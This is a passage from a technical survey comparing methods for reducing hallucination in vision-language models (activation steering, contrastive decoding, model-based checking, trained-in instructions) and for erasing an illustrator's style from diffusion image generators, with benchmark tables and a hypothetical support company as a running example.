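Recall matters because a model can avoid mentioning absent objects by mentioning fewer objects. DPO nearly halved the share of faulty captions on Qwen, but the captions also left out many more objects that were present. TLVS achieved a similar reduction with little loss of recall. None of the three methods changed Qwen's performance on POPE much, but all of them raised its HallusionBench accuracy by six to eight points.

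Part of TLVS's benefit comes from training. Its vectors start as the average difference between tokens that depend on the picture and tokens that don't, but Zhang and colleagues then train them on the same human corrections that DPO uses. With untrained vectors and a fixed strength, TLVS barely changed the share of LLaVA responses containing a hallucination on another benchmark, AMBER (36.4% to 35.9%). The training lowered it to 28.1%, and varying the strength lowered it to 19.7%.

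TLVS chooses the strength by running the model with and without the picture at every step. On LLaVA, this raised the time per token from 31.3 to 64.0 ms and memory use by less than 1%. DPO adds no time per token after training, so the operators of a busy service might prefer it even where TLVS is more accurate.

### Checking the answer with another model

A second model can also check the first model's reply for mistakes. For example, an object detector could search the router photo for a cable, and a language model could then rewrite the reply. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, object that these methods require a complex pipeline and delay the final answer. The delay is hard to avoid because the checker can't check a claim until it is finished, and the rewriter has to regenerate much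 of the text.

Checking a model's output with a second model doesn't require access to the first model's activations or weights, so it also works with closed models. Its accuracy depends on the second model, which may also miss details such as a thin grey cable on a grey desk. Other methods check during generation. CLIP-guided decoding, for example, favours text that a separate image-and-text model scores as similar to the picture.

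Retrieval can find a manual that explains what a red light on the router means, but no document in Northline's files can show whether this customer's cable is plugged in.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tries to subtract the model's expectations about text from its predictions. The software runs the model on the normal input to get logits $z$ and on a worse input, such as a blurred picture, to get logits $z^-$. It then picks the next token using

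$$(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-.$$

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the same rule as $z + \alpha(z - z^-)$, which makes its purpose clearer. The rule further raises a token's score if the good picture raised it, and $\alpha$ scales the increase.

Suppose the model is about to name an object next to the router, and the picture shows a mug but no cable. With the clear picture, "cable" scores 3 and "mug" scores 2. With the blurred one, they score 2.5 and 0. If $\alpha$ = 1, "cable" gets 2 × 3 − 2.5 = 3.5 and "mug" gets 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, so the model names the mug. But if the blurred scores were 1 for "cable" and 1.5 for "mug", the results would be 5 and 2.5, and contrastive decoding would make the model more likely to name the missing cable.

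Blurring the picture changes the activations of every token that attends to it, so the software can't work out $z^-$ from the first run. It has to process both inputs during prefill, keep a KV cache for each and run the model twice for every new token.

Methods differ mainly in how they produce $z^-$. VCD adds noise to the picture, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention. CRoPS, by Anand and colleagues, subtracts two sets of logits. The first comes from an input without the most important image tokens, and the second comes from an input without the picture or the most important words. The second set gets more weight as the reply gets longer and the picture matters less.

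They timed these methods on one A100 while LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote captions for COCO pictures:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 215 | 15.7 | 57.0% |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 531 | 16.7 | 50.7% |
| VCD | 550 | 17.9 | 53.3% |
| SID | 510 | 16.6 | 48.9% |
| CRoPS | 652 | 16.9 | 39.5% |

CRoPS had by far the fewest faulty captions, and its recall of 76.3% was slightly above ordinary sampling's 75.0%. It took three times as long as sampling, though Anand and colleagues call its overhead minimal. VCD did worse than beam search, a standard technique that keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and is not designed to reduce hallucination.

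*HTDC* (Liu, 2026) reduces the delay by using contrast only when the model's preferred tokens keep changing across several late layers. It checks for this by converting those layers' activations into token scores. If the preferred tokens keep changing, it runs the model twice more, once with a degraded picture and once without the content of the question. On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the extra runs were triggered at 5.3% of steps. Latency per token was 60.8 ms normally, 71.1 ms with HTDC, 168.8 ms with VCD and 169.8 ms with ICD. The trigger rate might differ for longer answers.

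### Side effects of contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding can damage answers that were already right. In Liu's tests, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) cut LLaVA-1.5's recall in captions from 61.9% to 26.5% and its score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, from 29.9 to 7.1. On the newer Qwen3-VL, VCD left the MM-Vet score at 69.0. HTDC raised the MM-Vet score slightly on both models, but recall in Qwen3-VL's captions fell from 46.8% to 39.4%.

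The collapse on LLaVA is probably not typical of VCD. Anand and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that VCD slightly increased LLaVA's recall. The teams used different generation settings, and Liu's result may be due to a poor setting or an implementation problem. Still, the collapse is a reason for developers to test general abilities before using VCD.

### What CONCOR found

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, argue that the usual tests can't establish whether contrast itself helps, because most methods also discard tokens to which the original model assigns low probability. This filter reduced hallucination for all four methods they tested, without changing how those methods produce the contrast.

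Contrast can also cause problems in captions by changing the adjectives, which can affect the objects mentioned later. When Chen and colleagues gave a model a more descriptive opening that named no extra objects, the share of continuations that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 20.0% to 31.7%.

Yes-or-no questions can reward a tendency to say yes. VCD increased correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.6%, but it also increased wrong "yes" answers from 8.1% to 10.4%, so overall accuracy hardly changed. SID had the same bias, yet it scored slightly higher than AvisC, which improved both kinds of answer.

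CONCOR avoids these problems with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about COCO pictures. Each question offers five objects, and the wrong ones include objects that often appear in similar scenes. For every object, the benchmark computes $\Delta = z - z^-$ before any filtering. It then subtracts the average $\Delta$ of the absent objects from that of the objects in the picture, so a positive result means that contrast favours the objects that are present.

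These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one right answer. The unmodified model scored 71.1%.

| Method | Contrast favours the true object | Errors corrected / introduced | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 / 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 / 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 / 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 / 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

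VCD, the best-known method, favoured absent objects more often than present ones. Increasing $\alpha$ strengthens the correction without changing its direction, which is why it helped ICD and AvisC but harmed VCD and SID. SID corrected the most errors at the normal strength, but it also made some large mistakes, and more of these changed the final answer when $\alpha$ was higher.

A method that works reliably on one model may not work on another. On the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, ICD favoured the true object on only 5.6% of questions and lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. AvisC improved accuracy in all eight combinations of model and question type. CONCOR covers only object names and two older model families, so it doesn't show how well a current model using AvisC would describe a router.

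### Dynamic multimodal activation steering

Steering avoids the second run if the vectors are ready beforehand. Yin and colleagues use two kinds of vector in dynamic multimodal activation steering (DMAS), because they found that truthful answers and attention to the picture depended largely on different attention heads. The method works as follows:

1. Software sorts questions about pictures into four groups by meaning. For each group, it runs the model on the same pictures with true and false answers and averages the differences in the attention heads' outputs. This gives four truthfulness vectors.
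2. An object detector lists what is in a picture. The model processes the clear picture with a sentence naming those objects, then a noisy copy with a sentence naming absent ones. The difference gives a vector for visual perception.
3. When a user asks a question, a small text encoder finds the group with the most similar questions and selects its truthfulness vector.
4. The software adds this vector to the heads where true and false answers differed most, and the visual vector to the heads where the clear and noisy pictures differed most.

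Yin and colleagues call the method training-free, but a developer still has to choose two strengths and how many heads to change. The values they list give 726 possible combinations. Performance collapsed when the strengths were too high or the method changed too many heads.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DMAS reduced the share of COCO captions that mention an object not in the image from 51.0% to 30.8%. The truthfulness vectors alone reduced it to 34.2%, and the visual vector alone reduced it to 42.4%. Yin and colleagues don't report recall for these captions, so the model may have avoided some errors by mentioning fewer objects. The MM-Vet score rose slightly, from 38.9 to 39.3, which suggests that the model kept its general abilities.

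The headline gain for DMAS on four MME tests, 94.66 points out of a possible 800, overstates the improvement. It is measured against a baseline of 565.33, but the unmodified model scored 604.99 when it always chose the most probable token, as the steered model did, which reduces the gain to 55 points. Newer models also gained less, with the share of faulty captions falling from 47.4% to 43.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% on InternVL3.

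DMAS increased latency only slightly on LLaVA, while VCD nearly doubled it. As in language models, applying fixed vectors took little compute.

### SteerVLM

*SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user describe how the model's behaviour should change by writing a target prompt, such as "double-checks pixels before answering", and an opposite, such as "answers without checking pixels". A small trained module compares the current activation $x$ with the activations for the two prompts. It also uses the activation $u$ that the model would have had at that point without steering.

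The first part of the module, the Steerer, shrinks these vectors to an eighth of their size. It uses two attention layers to combine them, then expands the result into a proposed change $s$. The second part, the SteeringGate, computes a number between 0 and 1 for every dimension of $s$. Those numbers form a vector $g$, and the new activation is

$$x' = x + \lambda\,(g \odot s),$$

where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. If $s$ = (2,−1) and $g$ = (0.5,0), for example, only the first number changes, by $\lambda$. The same module acts after attention in every layer, so the user doesn't have to choose a layer.

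The module has only 0.14% as many parameters as the model, but it needs a lot of preparation. Siyakumar and colleagues started from about 61,000 pictures and used a 72-billion-parameter model to write responses that reflected one prompt of each pair. They then trained the module on eight A100s. The trained module can use new pairs of prompts without further training.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SteerVLM raised POPE accuracy from 84.5% to 86.4%, using prompts about hallucination that were not in its training data. A direct adaptation of CAA, a method that works on text, lowered accuracy to 56.2%.

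SteerVLM increased GPU time from 136.7 to 372.2 ms in one test and nearly doubled the number of operations, mostly because it runs the model a second time to obtain $u$. Siyakumar and colleagues think they can reduce the delay by running the two passes in parallel, but acknowledge that their method is less efficient than fine-tuning.

### Training long instructions into the weights

Northline's assistant might also need rules about pictures, such as when to ask for a clearer photo and which diagnostic tool to use. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* that commercial assistants have instructions of about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, whereas a typical user's message has 50 to 200. They train the instructions into the model's weights so that the prompt no longer has to include them.

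TriMPI trains the model in three stages. The model first trains on the text of the instructions and worked examples, with a loss that leaves out the image tokens. It then trains on examples that reason through the rules before answering. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes some answers with the instructions in its input and some without them. The training treats every answer as if the model had written it without the instructions, so it can learn from the answers it wrote with them.

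Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two sets of rules about picture contents, one purely in text and one with example pictures, and a set of rules about tools:

| Method | Text rules | Rules with pictures | Tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the input | 13.2% | 5.7% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 17.8% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
| Best version of TriMPI | 77.8% | 85.0% | 81.1% |

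Training the rules in removed up to 93.9% of the prompt's tokens and 85.7% of prefill time. Caching the instructions would already avoid much of that prefill work, so the larger benefit is accuracy. That benefit depends on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet, with the rules only in its prompt, scored 90.1% on the text rules, higher than the trained 7-billion-parameter model.

The researchers also tested revised rules by putting them in the input of models they had already trained. The best TriMPI versions followed the revised rules 59.4% of the time for text, 85.2% for rules with pictures and 63.0% for tools. These models can follow some revised rules without retraining, but not reliably enough for important ones.

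Ordinary fine-tuning harmed other abilities most when there was little training data. Training on the small set of tool examples significantly lowered scores on MMMU-Pro and MMLU-Pro, which test general reasoning with and without pictures, but training on the larger sets of rules did not. TriMPI preserved these abilities in both cases.

### How an image generator works

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise, usually in a compressed version of the picture, and remove it gradually. At each step, a network estimates which part of the current image is noise, and the software removes some of it. This often takes 20 to 50 steps, though some newer models are trained to do it in one to four. The prompt guides each step through cross-attention, which weighs how relevant each word is to each part of the image.

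Suppose Northline's marketing team uses an image generator, and the company has promised not to imitate a particular illustrator. The company can remove the illustrator's style by changing the input, training the model, editing its weights or steering it.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt names what the picture should not contain. It uses guidance, which combines two noise estimates at each step:

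$$\hat\epsilon = (1+\alpha)\,\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \alpha\,\epsilon_{\text{negative}}.$$

This is the formula for contrastive decoding, applied to noise instead of logits. Image generators commonly use guidance with an empty prompt in the second position to make pictures match the text more closely. Replacing the empty prompt with the illustrator's name therefore requires no extra computation. On a fast model that doesn't use guidance, it would add a second run of the model at every step.

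A negative prompt needs no preparation, but it pushes the image away from whatever the model associates with the name, which could include an ordinary technique like watercolour. Anyone who controls the request can also leave the negative prompt out.

### Fine-tuning and closed-form editing

Fine-tuning can build a similar push into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, train a copy of the model so that its noise estimate for the illustrator's name becomes

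$$\epsilon_0 - \eta(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0),$$

where $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_0$ are the original model's estimates with the name and with an empty prompt. If these are 3 and 2, and $\eta$ = 1, the target is 1, which lies on the other side of the neutral estimate. The method needs no pictures by the illustrator, because the original model supplies the training targets. It does need a training run for the concept, but generating a picture afterwards takes no longer than before.

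Closed-form editing replaces training with a single calculation. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) changes the matrices through which words enter cross-attention. For each matrix $W$, it finds a new matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c \in \text{remove}} \lVert W'c - v_c \rVert^2 + \sum_{c \in \text{keep}} \lVert W'c - Wc \rVert^2,$$

where $c$ is the vector for a word or phrase and $v_c$ is the replacement value, such as the one for "art". This resembles the way MEMIT edits facts, and takes minutes at most for a single concept.

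The calculation also shows why the edit degrades related styles. Suppose $W$ leaves every pair of numbers unchanged, the illustrator's vector is (1,0), and the replacement value is (0,1). The smallest change to $W$ that sends (1,0) to (0,1) also changes the output for a similar illustrator at (0.8,0.6), to (0,1.4). If Northline adds that illustrator to the list of styles to keep, an exact solution still exists, but it changes the output for (0,1), which is on neither list, to (1.33,−0.33), because the list protects only the styles on it.

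### Steering an image generator

Linear-AcT, the activation transport method described earlier, also works on image generators. Rodríguez and colleagues tested it on two fast models with prompts that asked for an object, such as a pink elephant, to be left out. The unmodified models tended to draw the object anyway, and steering made this less common. The method needs little preparation, and the user can adjust the strength of the steering for each picture.

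*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from many denoising steps, finds the features most specific to a concept, and reverses them while the model generates an image. The same SAE can be used for many concepts, but it must run at every denoising step, which adds some time to each image.

The benchmark *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) measures how much removing one style or object damages a model's ability to draw others. Fine-tuning and closed-form editing both removed nearly all of the target styles, but closed-form editing did more damage to other styles. SAeUron removed styles almost as well and left other styles nearly intact, but it removed objects less thoroughly than fine-tuning did.

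| Method | Preparation | Added cost per picture | Main risk to related concepts | How someone could restore the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | None | None if guidance is already on | Pushes away everything the words evoke | Leave out the negative prompt |
| Fine-tuning | A training run | None | Changes to shared weights | Train the model again |
| Closed-form editing | A short calculation | None | Concepts missing from the list to keep | Reverse the edit or train again |
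| Linear-AcT | Contrasting prompts and fitted maps | Small | Other differences between the prompts | Switch off steering |
| SAE features | Training an SAE, then choosing features | An SAE run at each step | Features that several concepts share | Remove the SAE |

A concept often remains in a model after the weights are changed to remove it, although this approach looks more permanent than steering. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) learned a new word vector from example pictures of each removed concept. With this vector in the prompt, the edited models could draw the concept again without further changes to their weights. The erasure methods had mostly just broken the link between the concept's name and its appearance.

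SAeUron held up better against prompts designed to bring a concept back, because it acts on the image's activations whatever words the user types. That protection lasts only while Northline controls the server, because if it released the model, anyone who downloaded it could run it without the SAE.
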